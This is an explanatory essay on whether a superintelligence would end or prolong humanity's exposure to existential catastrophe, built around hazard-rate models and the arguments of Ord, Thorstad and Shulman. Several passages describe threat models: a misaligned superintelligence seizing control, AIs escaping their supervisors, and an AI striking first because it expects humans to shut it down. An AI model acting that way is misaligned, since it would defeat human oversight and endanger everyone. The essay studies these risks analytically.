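# Would a superintelligence end humanity's exposure to existential catastrophe or prolong it?

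## What is the window of vulnerability?

The window of vulnerability is the period in which the risk of existential catastrophe is so high that humanity is unlikely to survive for long. Many who write about human extinction believe we are in it now, because nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and advanced AI give people ways to destroy themselves that their ancestors lacked. If the risk stayed at the levels some of these writers estimate, an existential catastrophe would probably occur within a few centuries.

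Some people hope that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would end the danger. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found six chains from five speakers that support this view. The speakers argue that humanity faces threats from nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change, that an advanced AI could identify and neutralise them, and that AI is therefore more likely to prevent humanity's self-destruction than to cause it. Opponents reply that the danger could continue after such a machine arrives, at a lower or higher level.

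### The basic terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) lists three forms: extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, and "a failed world with no way back". All three are permanent, unlike ordinary disasters. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone. Only the second is sure to be an existential catastrophe, because the survivors of the first might rebuild.

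*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the role of permanence in a formula. Let $p_{\text{cat}}$ be the chance of some specified catastrophe, and $Q_{\text{cat}}$ the chance that humanity, having suffered it, still avoids every permanent endpoint. The existential risk by that route is

$$p_{\text{cat}}(1 - Q_{\text{cat}})$$

A disaster with a 10 percent chance of happening and an 80 percent chance of recovery therefore contributes two percentage points. The paper adds another term for worlds that reach a permanently bad outcome without the specified catastrophe. This term would include a gradual decline into irreversible misrule, even though it couldn't be dated to a specific day.

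A superintelligence is an AI system, or group of systems, that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the word in 2014. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Center on Long-Term Risk, includes writing novels and persuading people among the required skills, so a chess engine that beats every grandmaster does not qualify. Some surveys set a lower bar. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a 2014 survey of experts about machines that greatly surpass every human "in most professions", which a machine could do without being able to keep a planet safe.

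A technological singularity is a period of extremely rapid technological change brought about by AI that improves AI. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, the mathematician John von Neumann used "singularity" in the 1950s for a point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensible. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect a century's worth of progress in a decade once AI can stand in for human researchers, even if AI does not speed up its own development. At ten times the historical speed, the seven years between the first atomic bomb and the first hydrogen bomb would shrink to about eight months.

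The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe in a given year or century, supposing none has happened before it. An 80-year-old's chance of dying within the year is a hazard rate, and people who died at 60 do not enter into it. If the hazard rate in century $i$ is $r_i$, the chance of surviving $n$ centuries is

$$(1-r_1)(1-r_2)\cdots(1-r_n)$$

Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If the risk stayed the same next century, humanity would have a 69 percent chance of surviving both. A one-in-six risk per century, spread evenly, is about 0.18 percent a year.

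Some writers start from a lower figure than Ord's. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy uses an "annual peril rate", the extra yearly risk of death during a dangerous period, which he derives from forecasts in a tournament on existential risk. The tournament's superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at about 0.01 percent. This estimate does not directly conflict with Ord's, because his covers all causes. But someone who thought every cause was that unlikely would see almost no window of vulnerability.

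### From the time of perils to existential security

In *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) imagined a progression that many planets might share. Life appears, then intelligence, then technology, and science brings powers that can save or take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations set limits on what may be done and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish.

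Sagan pointed to the delay between developing a technology and discovering its dangers. Industry developed CFCs, a family of refrigerants, in the 1920s and 1930s, but scientists discovered only in 1974 that they attack the ozone layer. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, but scientists did not understand the global consequences of thermonuclear war until 1983. Given such delays, Sagan thought people had probably created other dangers that were still undiscovered, some perhaps more serious.

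An obvious objection is that every generation thinks its own time is special. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott III based a calculation on that suspicion. Assuming only that people alive today do not occupy a privileged moment, Gott concluded with 97.5 percent confidence that the species would last no more than 8 million years, and with the same confidence that it would last at least 12 years. Sagan found the argument "vaporish" and answered that the present is unusual, because a species has for the first time become able both to wipe itself out and to settle other worlds. Sagan therefore thought humanity's short-term prospects were worse than Gott's calculation implied, and its long-term prospects better if it survives the short term.

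The same book describes a danger in protective technology, since equipment that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Sagan thought misuse was far more likely than an imminent impact, so he advised waiting, certainly for decades and probably for centuries, until political institutions had improved. Using a superintelligence to protect humanity raises a similar problem, but there is less agreement about how long it is safe to wait.

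Ord opened the first chapter of *The Precipice* with Sagan's passage. In the book, the period begins with the first atomic bomb. Ord's best guess is that the risk of existential catastrophe was about one in a hundred in the twentieth century and is one in six in this one, and that it will rise in later centuries if humanity's power keeps growing faster than its wisdom. Humanity cannot survive many centuries of that, so the period must be short, ending when people either bring the risk down to a sustainable level or destroy themselves. This argument gives no reason to expect the better outcome, but Ord thinks humanity will probably come through because people cause these risks and can address them.

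Ord calls the safe condition after the window existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". *What is existential security?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that collects Ord's remarks on the idea, adds that the risk need not reach zero but must either keep trending downwards or hold steady at an extremely low level. Getting there involves escaping the immediate dangers and building safeguards to manage dangers nobody has yet foreseen.

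The time of perils hypothesis is the view that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose models of the value of survival depend heavily on this hypothesis, doubts it. People usually think the risk is high because new technology has unprecedented destructive power. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad observes that future technology will be even more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk should rise. Someone who expects it to fall has to explain what will cause the fall. Thorstad finds appeals to growing wisdom and wealth inadequate. He sets aside the possibility that AI might end the perils, for example by putting civilisation under one entity able to manage the risks, because the topic is too large for a single paper.

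### Three futures after a superintelligence

If humanity creates a superintelligence and its creation is not itself a catastrophe, the hazard rate that remains is the post-singularity risk. This risk could develop in three ways.

The risk could fall so far that long survival becomes likely, which would close the window. *What is existential security?* gives the example of a risk of one in 100 trillion a year, which adds up to only about 1 percent over a trillion years. In a 2022 comment reproduced in the EA Forum's *Time of perils* entry, the researcher Carl Shulman thinks it quite likely that the risk will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He argues that wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters, cheap detection and sterilisation would protect them from disease, and aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI. Aligned AI could also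 police a ban on war with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Much depends on this enforcement, because defences against known dangers may not work against weapons that nobody has invented yet, whereas lasting enforcement might guarantee protection from them.

The risk could also fall, but not far enough to close the window. Ord points out that at 1 percent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, a twentieth of the time it has already survived. People living with that risk might feel perfectly secure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that because no nuclear war has happened so far, states show the same complacency and act as though deterrence could never fail, when its eventual failure is a statistical "near-certainty". Failure is near-certain only if its yearly chance does not keep shrinking towards zero. If the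 chance does not shrink, the window stays open for longer, and a long period without a catastrophe is poor evidence that it has closed.

In the third future, the risk stays level or rises. At a one-in-six risk per century, humanity would have about a 16 percent chance of surviving ten centuries. Michael Nielsen (2025), a researcher at the Astera Institute, gives a reason to expect the risk to persist even if no AI escapes control. He argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence confers, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. Whoever commanded an obedient superintelligence would have that power.

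*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) goes further and traces the danger to general intelligence itself. An intelligent agent can change its environment in ways it can't fully predict, so even a well-aligned superintelligence may create existential risks. The argument is explicitly conditional on general intelligence being a net harm to a species' survival. It also depends on foresight lagging behind power in machines as it has in people, and a superintelligence would presumably have much more of both.

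### Surviving the transition

A misaligned superintelligence that seized control might end war and disease and then rule undisturbed for a billion years. That world would be stable, but its window of vulnerability would not have closed in the relevant sense. If the takeover killed humanity or permanently removed its control over its future, the catastrophe would already have happened, and the hazard rate, which assumes no earlier catastrophe, would no longer apply. A takeover that people later reversed would be different because the loss would not be permanent.

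In a world that builds a superintelligence, humanity's chance of long survival is the product of three chances: that it reaches that point, that it survives the creation of the machine, and that it then avoids catastrophe for the rest of its future. Whether a superintelligence closes the window of vulnerability is a question about the third chance.

Humanity may be far from certain to survive the transition to superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects some estimates of the risk from AI. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, spoke in 2023 of a 20 percent probability of a catastrophic outcome. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences,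 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. These estimates are judgements, and none of them separates the risk of creating a superintelligence from the risk afterwards. But if the transition alone carried a 20 percent risk, humanity would have at most an 80 percent chance of long-term survival, even if the superintelligence then protected it perfectly. Someone can therefore consistently believe that a superintelligence would close the window of vulnerability and that nobody should build one soon.

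A world government with total surveillance might stop every bomb and every plague, but if its rule were terrible and permanent, that would be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived. Bostrom has proposed empowering a global government in case some future invention proves ruinous by default. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that this remedy would probably increase existential risk overall. The objection depends on how likely permanent tyranny is, which nobody knows, but tyranny should be counted alongside extinction. An arrangement that cut the risk of extinction from 20 percent to 1 percent but carried a 30 percent risk of irreversible tyranny would leave humanity at greater existential risk than before.

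### What the answer depends on

The number of powerful agents matters a great deal. One agency at the top of the world order could forbid dangerous projects, while several rivals would have to bargain with or deter one another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes how bargaining and deterrence could fail between humans and machines. Humans fear that AI will gain the upper hand, AI anticipates that humans may shut it down, and each side may have an incentive to strike first even if both would rather cooperate. Rivalry is more dangerous when attack is easy than when defence is, because one hostile actor among thousands of peaceful ones may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Easy attack also makes the lower barriers that worry Nielsen more serious.

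Other assumptions concern time. A protective superintelligence would have to keep its goals through every repair, copy and redesign, and even a small yearly chance of losing them would add up, as with any other hazard. It also matters whether new dangers eventually run out. Ord suggests that they might, because technology may reach a ceiling beyond which no new risks appear. Sagan's dates are a reason to think that people have not yet found all the dangers that come before that ceiling. Both views could be right, because the number of dangers could be large but finite.

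The last assumption is that nothing beyond the Earth threatens all of humanity at once. Sagan expected self-sufficient settlements on many worlds to insulate humanity from disasters such as an asteroid strike, which would destroy only one world. They would not protect against a danger that could reach every settlement. In a footnote, Sagan wondered whether civilisations that survive their own perils might stay silent for fear that some expansionist power is listening. If such powers exist, a superintelligence could remove every danger of human origin and still leave humanity exposed.

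## How low must the risk fall for the window to close?

If the hazard rate stays constant at $k$, humanity survives for about $1/k$ periods on average. At 0.01 percent a century, that is about 10,000 centuries, or a million years. Because a few very long survivals pull this average up, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 690,000 years and only a 37 percent chance of lasting a million.

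How low the hazard must be depends on how long we hope humanity will survive. At a constant hazard of $k$ per period, the chance of surviving $n$ periods is $(1-k)^n$. Solving for $k$ gives the highest hazard that still leaves a 50 or 90 percent chance of lasting a given time.

| Length of survival | Highest hazard for a 50 percent chance | Highest hazard for a 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| A million years | 1 in 14,000 a century | 1 in 95,000 a century |
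| A billion years | 1 in 14 million a century | 1 in 95 million a century |
| A trillion years | 1 in 14 billion a century | 1 in 95 billion a century |

Ord estimates the risk this century at one in six, about 2,400 times the loosest of these limits. But all the limits are above zero, so the window can close even if a tiny constant hazard remains, as long as the death of the last stars will end civilisation anyway.

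### Surviving without a time limit

A civilisation with no end date cannot settle for any constant hazard, because even a tiny one eventually catches up with it. Its hazard has to keep falling, and to fall fast enough. As long as no single century is certain to bring catastrophe, the chance of surviving forever is above zero only if the hazards of all future centuries add up to a finite sum:

$$r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \cdots < \infty$$

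If a century's hazard is $r$, the chance of surviving it is $1-r$, which is at most $e^{-r}$. The chance of surviving many centuries is therefore at most $e$ raised to minus the sum of their hazards. If that sum grows without limit, the chance of survival shrinks to zero. If the sum is finite, there is some century after which the remaining hazards add up to less than one. The chance of a catastrophe after that century cannot exceed the sum of those remaining hazards, so a civilisation that survives that long has some chance of never suffering one.

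Suppose the hazard is 20 percent this century and halves every century after that. The hazards of 20, 10, 5, 2.5 percent and so on add up to 40 percent. If the hazard in century $t$ is instead $0.2/t$, the series is 20, 10, 6.7, 5 percent and so on. This hazard also falls towards zero, but its sum grows without limit.

| Time survived | Chance if the hazard halves | Chance if the hazard is $0.2/t$ |
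|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 72 percent | 72 percent |
| 1,000 years | 65 percent | 54 percent |
| A million years | 65 percent | 14 percent |
| A billion years | 65 percent | 3 percent |
| Forever | 65 percent | 0 |

The two paths are identical for the first two centuries, so people living then could not tell from the hazard alone which path they were on. On the slower path, people a million years from now would face a hazard of only 0.002 percent a century and could reasonably feel safe. Yet each tenfold increase in time would still cut the remaining chance of survival by about 37 percent.

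*What is existential security?* quotes a gentler example from Ord. If the risk starts at 1 percent a century and falls by a tenth each century, humanity has about a 90.46 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. The risks for all centuries add up to 10 percent, which Ord compares to a "risk budget" that all generations must share. He thinks a steady decline may be easier than it sounds, because institutions and knowledge built in one century also reduce the risk in later ones.

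The sum has to include any dangerous periods that come later. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, a report from a research group that compares ways of doing good, allows for several "great filters", periods of unusually high risk separated by calmer eras. The time of perils is the special case with one filter. The report suggests that a civilisation which survived AI might later have to escape a dying sun or deal with unfriendly aliens. If humanity faced a filter with a 20 percent chance of extinction once every million years, and no other risks, it would have an 11 percent chance of lasting ten million years, even though almost every century would be safe.

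### What a safer future is worth

The economics of existential risk offers another way to ask how low the risk must fall. Ord devised a simple model of the value of humanity's future, and Thomas Adamczewski explained it at greater length. Thorstad (2022) called it the Ord–Adamczewski model in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, although Adamczewski gives Ord all the credit.

The model has three assumptions. Every century of human existence has the same value $v$, every century carries the same risk $r$, and every existential catastrophe is an extinction, after which there is no more value. The expected value of the future is then

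$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \cdots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

The whole future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk stays at 20 percent a century, and 999 if it stays at 0.1 percent.

Reducing the risk for only one century is worth surprisingly little. If an action cuts this century's risk $r$ by a fraction $f$, it adds $fr$ to the chance of getting through. Getting through is worth one century, valued at $v$, plus the future beyond it, which comes to $v/r$. The action is therefore worth $fr \times v/r = fv$, which doesn't depend on $r$. Halving the risk for a century is worth half a century whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1 percent, because a higher risk leaves more danger to remove but also shortens the future that is saved.

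In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad then lets the risk fall. Humanity faces a high risk $r$ for $N$ perilous centuries and a lower risk $r_l$ in every century after that. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$ is now worth

$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + fr(1-r)^{N-1}\,\frac{v(1-r_l)}{r_l}$$

The first term cannot exceed the value of a single century. The second is the reduction in this century's risk, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other perilous centuries and by the value of the safe future that follows. Thorstad calculates the total for an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent.

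| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1 percent | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01 percent | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

Thorstad concludes from this that the action has enormous value only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is very low. A person who faces a 20 percent chance of dying each day for one weekend should spend heavily on staying alive. If the same danger lasted all year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

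Only the second condition describes a closed window. The first concerns humanity's chance of surviving until the window closes. If the risk is 20 percent a century, that chance is 64 percent for two perilous centuries and about 1 in 70,000 for fifty. Thorstad also chose the conditions to answer a question about priorities, whether reducing existential risk is vastly more valuable than relieving poverty. The lowest later risk in Thorstad's table, 0.01 percent a century, most favors reducing existential risk, but it would still make survival for a billion years practically impossible.

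In an online discussion of Thorstad's argument, one participant applied the model to AI. Suppose an advanced AI permanently halved the risk, from 20 to 10 percent a century. The value of the future would rise from $4v$ to $9v$, which is good but far from astronomical. Humanity would last ten centuries on average instead of five, so an AI could make the world much safer without closing the window.

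Another participant asked in reply what could pose a 10 percent risk every century forever. Once a civilisation reaches technological maturity, the point at which it has invented all the major technologies that could shift power, it can build defences against every known danger without worrying that a new invention will get round them. A constant 10 percent risk would require a threat that has no defence, such as a collapse of the vacuum of space, or one whose defence is so expensive that nobody would pay for it. The participant guessed there was a 20 percent chance that such a threat exists.

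That guess is about the kind of universe we live in, so it should not enter the model as a 20 percent risk in each century. If it is right, there is an 80 percent chance that no such threat exists and the long-term risk can fall very far. A third participant thought the danger might come from the AIs themselves, which could escape control in any century as long as they were much cleverer than the people supervising them. Technological maturity would not remove that threat.

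### One century's risk and the risk of all centuries

In the debate over how much good it does to reduce existential risk, people often quote a single figure for the risk over the whole future. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such figures make huge changes look tiny. If $r_P$ is the risk in each century, the cumulative risk over $N$ centuries is

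$$r_C = 1-(1-r_P)^N$$

Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which would allow $10^{16}$ lives of a hundred years each. On that basis, he calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives.

A cut of that size in the cumulative risk, though it sounds trivial, requires humanity to have at least a one in 100 million chance of surviving the whole billion years. If the risk is constant, it must be below about 1.8 in a million per century. (Thorstad's figure of 1.6 is slightly too low.) If the present risk is 20 percent per century, it would have to fall by a factor of about 100,000 and stay that low.

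Thorstad adds that people alive today can do little about the risk a million centuries from now. This is a fair criticism of most proposals for reducing existential risk, such as a treaty or a stockpile of vaccines. It has less force against the hope that a superintelligence will close the window, because the hope is that one event could lower the risk in every later century. Thorstad's formulas in *High risk, low reward* allow for such an event. Cutting a 20 percent risk per century by nine-tenths in all centuries would be worth 45 extra centuries, and removing the risk completely would have infinite value. Thorstad knew of no proposal that could remove it completely, but the paper set AI aside.

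Another of the three mistakes is to ignore background risk, the danger from everything that an action leaves untouched. Ord attributes about 3 percentage points of this century's risk to engineered pandemics. If a superintelligence eliminated this risk and did nothing else, a hazard of 17 percent would fall to 14 percent, and humanity's average survival would rise from about six centuries to about seven. The hazard cannot fall below the risk from dangers that a superintelligence cannot remove or does not try to remove.

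### Does a constant hazard assume the answer?

Several critics object that a model with a constant later risk builds in eventual extinction. If the risk never falls below some positive level, the model rules out permanent survival by definition, so it cannot be evidence that humanity will fail to survive.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that assuming a fixed annual risk of extinction makes humanity's long-term survival look much too unlikely. Its example is the Stern Review, an influential report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year to discount the future. At that rate, humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving a century, which sounds plausible, but a 99.3 percent chance of dying out within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000.

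Part of the error comes from mixing state risks with step risks. A state risk, like that of nuclear war or an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as the world stays in a certain condition. A step risk is taken once, in passing from one condition to another. Creating a superintelligence may be mostly a step risk, in which case much of the danger is over once humanity gets through it. Anyone who applies Ord's figure for this century, more than half of which comes from AI, to every later century is counting the same step repeatedly. Even so, according to the post, some risk might persist after the transition unless a benign superintelligence gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors.

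Uncertainty about the rate makes an even larger difference. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure of 0.1 percent a year is at least ten times too high. Suppose that figure and 0.01 percent a year are equally likely to be right. Humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years is then 18 percent, the average of its chances under the two rates. Nearly all of this comes from the possibility that the lower rate is right. Averaging the rates instead would give 0.055 percent a year and incorrectly put the chance of survival at 0.4 percent.

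The same reasoning explains why the hazard should appear to fall over time. If humanity is still here in 10,000 years, the higher rate will almost certainly have been wrong, and people then should expect a risk close to 0.01 percent a year. Their estimate will be lower because survival is evidence for the lower rate, even though the risk in each possible world has stayed the same.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* uses this kind of uncertainty to defend work on existential risk. Even a risk of 0.001 percent per thousand years would leave humanity only a 0.0045 percent chance of surviving a billion years. But suppose there is a 10 percent chance that humanity could in principle reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10 percent chance that, having escaped one catastrophe, it would get there before another struck. Preventing that catastrophe would then be worth about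 a hundredth of what it would be if safety were guaranteed, which is still an astronomical amount. According to the post, advanced AI could well bring about such a state. *Extinction risk and longtermism* takes a similar view, giving a subjective estimate of a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

One commenter on *Contra Thorstad* noticed that the argument originally needed only a dangerous technology and a large future, but now also needs a technology that can reduce every other risk to nearly zero if people use it well. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence is possible will reject that premise.

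The critics are right that a constant-risk model alone doesn't justify confidence that the window will stay open. A 10 percent chance of a negligible hazard gives nearly a 10 percent chance of very long survival, whatever happens in the other 90 percent of cases. But they have not shown that a negligible hazard is likely. The pessimistic argument also works if the risk varies, as long as it never falls below some positive floor. The $0.2/t$ example shows that even without a floor, the chance of surviving forever is zero if the risk declines too slowly.

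*The discount rate is not zero* gives three reasons to expect such a floor: present threats persist, people can still create new ones, and the means of causing a catastrophe keep getting easier to obtain. The post concludes that humanity can expect to last about another 8,200 years, which corresponds to a constant hazard of about 1.2 percent a century. These reasons seem sound for a world of competing human states. A superintelligence that could enforce a ban on dangerous technology would weaken all three, so the estimate is a poor guide to the risk after one arrives.

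Uncertainty about the hazard also makes average survival times misleading. A comment titled *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* points out that if the long-run risk might be arbitrarily close to zero, the expected value of the future can be infinite even though every possible outcome is finite. For example, suppose the constant risk per century is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 percent. The average survival time is then infinite because the few cases with almost no risk last so long, yet humanity has only about a 1 percent chance of surviving a million years. The chance of surviving a definite length of time is therefore a better measure of whether a superintelligence would close the window.

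### How long could a locked-in state last?

The same calculation applies to lock-in, in which a superintelligence makes a state of affairs, such as a set of ruling values, stable for a very long time. If the state has a chance $k$ of ending each year, it lasts about $1/k$ years on average. With an annual chance of one in a million, it would last about a million years on average, which is short on cosmic timescales.

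Nobody knows what $k$ would be. One tentative estimate puts it between one in a trillion and one in 100,000 a year, a range its proposer thinks has about an even chance of containing the true figure. The upper figure comes from telephone and electricity networks, whose engineers aim for 99.999 percent reliability. The lower one assumes that a superintelligence would be many times better than people at preventing disasters. The comparison with networks is weak because their reliability measures the share of time they are working, not the chance that they will fail permanently. A network can meet the target and still be down for about five minutes a year.

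The average duration of a locked-in state ranges from 100,000 years at the upper value of $k$ to a trillion years at the lower value. The state would have about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a million years in the first case, and a 99.9 percent chance of lasting a billion in the second. A range this wide leaves open almost every answer to whether lock-in could close the window.

More intelligence need not mean a smaller $k$. A more intelligent machine should be better at avoiding accidents, but it may also find that a different arrangement serves its goals better and deliberately end the existing one. $k$ would probably also change over time. It would be high while the machine still had rivals on Earth, lower once it was in control, and higher again if it met another civilisation. The end of a protective state would not itself be an existential catastrophe, since people might replace it,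 but they would be exposed again until they did.

### The premises behind a very low hazard

*Charting the precipice* (Bernard, 2023), another report from Rethink Priorities, uses a list of premises rather than a formula for the hazard. It gives 18 premises that would have to be true for work on existential risk to be overwhelmingly valuable because aligned AI will end the time of perils. They fall into four groups: existential risk is high now (six premises), aligned AI will reduce it drastically (five), the future will be large and good (five), and the right moral theory adds up the value of all lives and gives future ones nearly full weight (two).

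The report collects arguments and uncertainties for each premise but does not defend a probability for any of them. It concludes that the complete case deserves low credence. As an illustration, Rethink Priorities calculates that if all 18 premises were necessary and independent, the conclusion would have a probability of 0.00038 percent given 50 percent credence in each premise, and 0.56 percent given 75 percent credence in each.

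These products exaggerate the difficulty, as the report acknowledges. The premises are not independent, because an AI that could stop engineered pandemics could probably also stop a misaligned rival. Some premises may be unnecessary, and any plan looks hopeless if divided into enough steps. Most of the 18 are also irrelevant to whether the window closes, since human survival does not depend on whether farm animals have good lives or whether future people count as much as present ones.

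The five premises in the second group bear directly on this question. They are that aligned AI can solve the other existential risks, that it also eliminates the risk from misaligned AI, that it stays aligned indefinitely, that no bad actor ever controls an AI that simply follows its developers' intentions, and that no unknown dangers remain without a plan to address them. If the five were independent, 75 percent confidence in each would give a 24 percent chance that all hold, and 90 percent confidence would give 59 percent.

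But three-quarters is a high probability for a premise that covers all of time. An AI stays aligned indefinitely only if it stays aligned in every century, so its chance of doing so, like the chance of survival, is the product of the chances for each century. For that product to reach 75 percent, the risks of losing alignment in all future centuries must total no more than about 29 percent.

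## How could a superintelligence close the window?

*Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'* (Shulman, 2022) lists seven developments that could bring the risk of existential catastrophe close to zero within a few centuries. Five are defences against particular kinds of damage. A superintelligence could help to invent these, but people might also invent them without one. The other two, aligned AI that blocks misaligned AI and policies that AI enforces, matter most to the argument because they could also protect against unknown dangers.

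### Defences against particular dangers

Shulman begins with immunity to natural disasters. Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes at about one in 10,000 a century, which is much lower than the risk from human causes but too high if humanity is to have a very long future. A richer civilisation could deflect asteroids and make enough food to survive a supervolcanic eruption. But people could misuse deflection equipment, as Sagan warned, so immunity to asteroids depends partly on a policy that keeps the equipment from people who would misuse it.

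Shulman expects cheap detection everywhere, barriers and sterilisation to protect people against disease. Sensors could find an unfamiliar pathogen before many people caught it, filters could stop it from spreading between people, and sterilising equipment could destroy it in the air. Unlike vaccines, barriers and sterilisation can work against a pathogen that nobody has identified. But they would have to be nearly universal and keep pace with the number of people able to make pathogens. Another participant in the discussion observed that a level of safety that is acceptable with ten high-containment laboratories may be unacceptable with a hundred.

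Shulman claims that technology would protect neutral countries from nuclear winter, the global cooling and crop failure that could follow a nuclear war if soot from burning cities blocked the sun. It would not save the cities that the war destroyed, but a country able to produce food without sunlight could survive a war it took no part in. Cheap local production would also help survivors. Factories now rely on suppliers across the world, but if a small region could make most goods from designs and common materials, industry could regrow from almost anywhere. In the formula $p_{\text{cat}}(1-Q_{\text{cat}})$, these measures raise the chance of recovery, $Q_{\text{cat}}$, and may leave the chance of war, $p_{\text{cat}}$, unchanged. If so, raising $Q_{\text{cat}}$ from 80 to 99 percent would cut the existential risk from war to a twentieth of its previous level.

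Space settlement, the fifth defence, would protect humanity from disasters confined to one place. An intelligent enemy could still look for gaps in all five defences.

### Protection by aligned AI

A reader of Shulman's comment worried that people with bad intentions might build misaligned AIs and destabilise a world that already had an aligned AI. The reader thought this alone could carry a 1 to 5 percent risk of extinction per century, in which case humanity would last only another 2,000 to 10,000 years on average.

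Shulman answered that a rogue AI is dangerous today because it has so much room to grow. The solar system could support trillions of AIs for every person now alive, and nearly all of that capacity is unused. Once aligned AIs had expanded into it, a new rogue AI would have no free resources to multiply with. Aligned AIs would vastly outnumber it, and some could work as police, finding rogue systems and preventing people from building them.

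Shulman put the remaining risk of extinction at around one in a million per century, about as likely as an encounter with an alien civilisation. This estimate leaves out exotic possibilities, such as someone turning off a simulation that we live in. At that rate, humanity would have a 99 percent chance of lasting another million years but almost no chance of lasting a billion. Most people would consider the window closed, though it would not be closed by the strictest standards.

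The aligned AIs would have to come first, and they would have to be reliable as a group. Outnumbering a rival by a trillion to one gives little protection if the aligned AIs are all copies of one system with the same flaw, because whatever corrupts one copy may corrupt them all.

The last item on the list is stable policy. States could sign a treaty renouncing war with weapons of mass destruction, enforced by AI systems they had built and inspected together. If the AIs that ran military equipment were also trustworthy, they would not take part in a coup or help a government break the treaty. A new government can now abandon its predecessor's promises, but this would be much harder if the AIs running its weapons would not obey illegal orders.

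Shulman expects the world to move from one arrangement to another until it reaches one that lasts. This is reasonable if each arrangement has a fair chance of leading to a permanent one. But extinction is permanent and a dictatorship might be, so the argument gives a reason to expect stability but not safety. Shulman thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching a safe and stable state. This estimate is a judgement based mainly on the two items that involve aligned AI.

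### Could people simply become wiser?

Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objects that neither explains what would make humanity so much wiser or how the change would reduce the risk. Bostrom suggests that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudice recedes and people get used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad finds such a rise plausible but far too small to produce the enormous fall in risk that the time of perils hypothesis requires.

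Ord's version treats humanity as a young agent that may acquire virtues its individual members lack. Thorstad examines two of them, unity and patience. Each country now considers mainly its own people's safety, while a united world would consider everyone's. But a country with 5 percent of the world's population already counts a twentieth of the benefit, so unity could make safety at most twenty times as important to it. Only China and India are that large, though the United States, with about 4 percent, gives a similar result. Some governments have appointed commissioners to protect future generations, but Thorstad doubts that voters would accept a system much more patient than they are.

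The calculation about unity leaves out unity's most important effect, which is that a common authority could end an arms race even if it cared no more about survival than the rival countries did. Two countries that care intensely about survival may still build weapons that endanger them both, because neither can trust the other to stop.

Thorstad expressly leaves the argument from AI unanswered in his paper, so his objection to wisdom does not settle whether a superintelligence could supply the missing coordination. If it could, people would still need enough wisdom to build it well, but for a shorter time. In an online discussion of the paper's models, he said it was very important to be right about AI, because the case for reducing existential risk might depend largely on views about it.

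### One agency at the top

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligence or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth.

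All singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone acts sensibly for themselves but the result is one that nobody wants. In an arms race, each side would prefer that neither had a new weapon, but each builds it for fear of being the only one without it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes the race to build superintelligence this way. The entrepreneur Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, but has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would go ahead without him.

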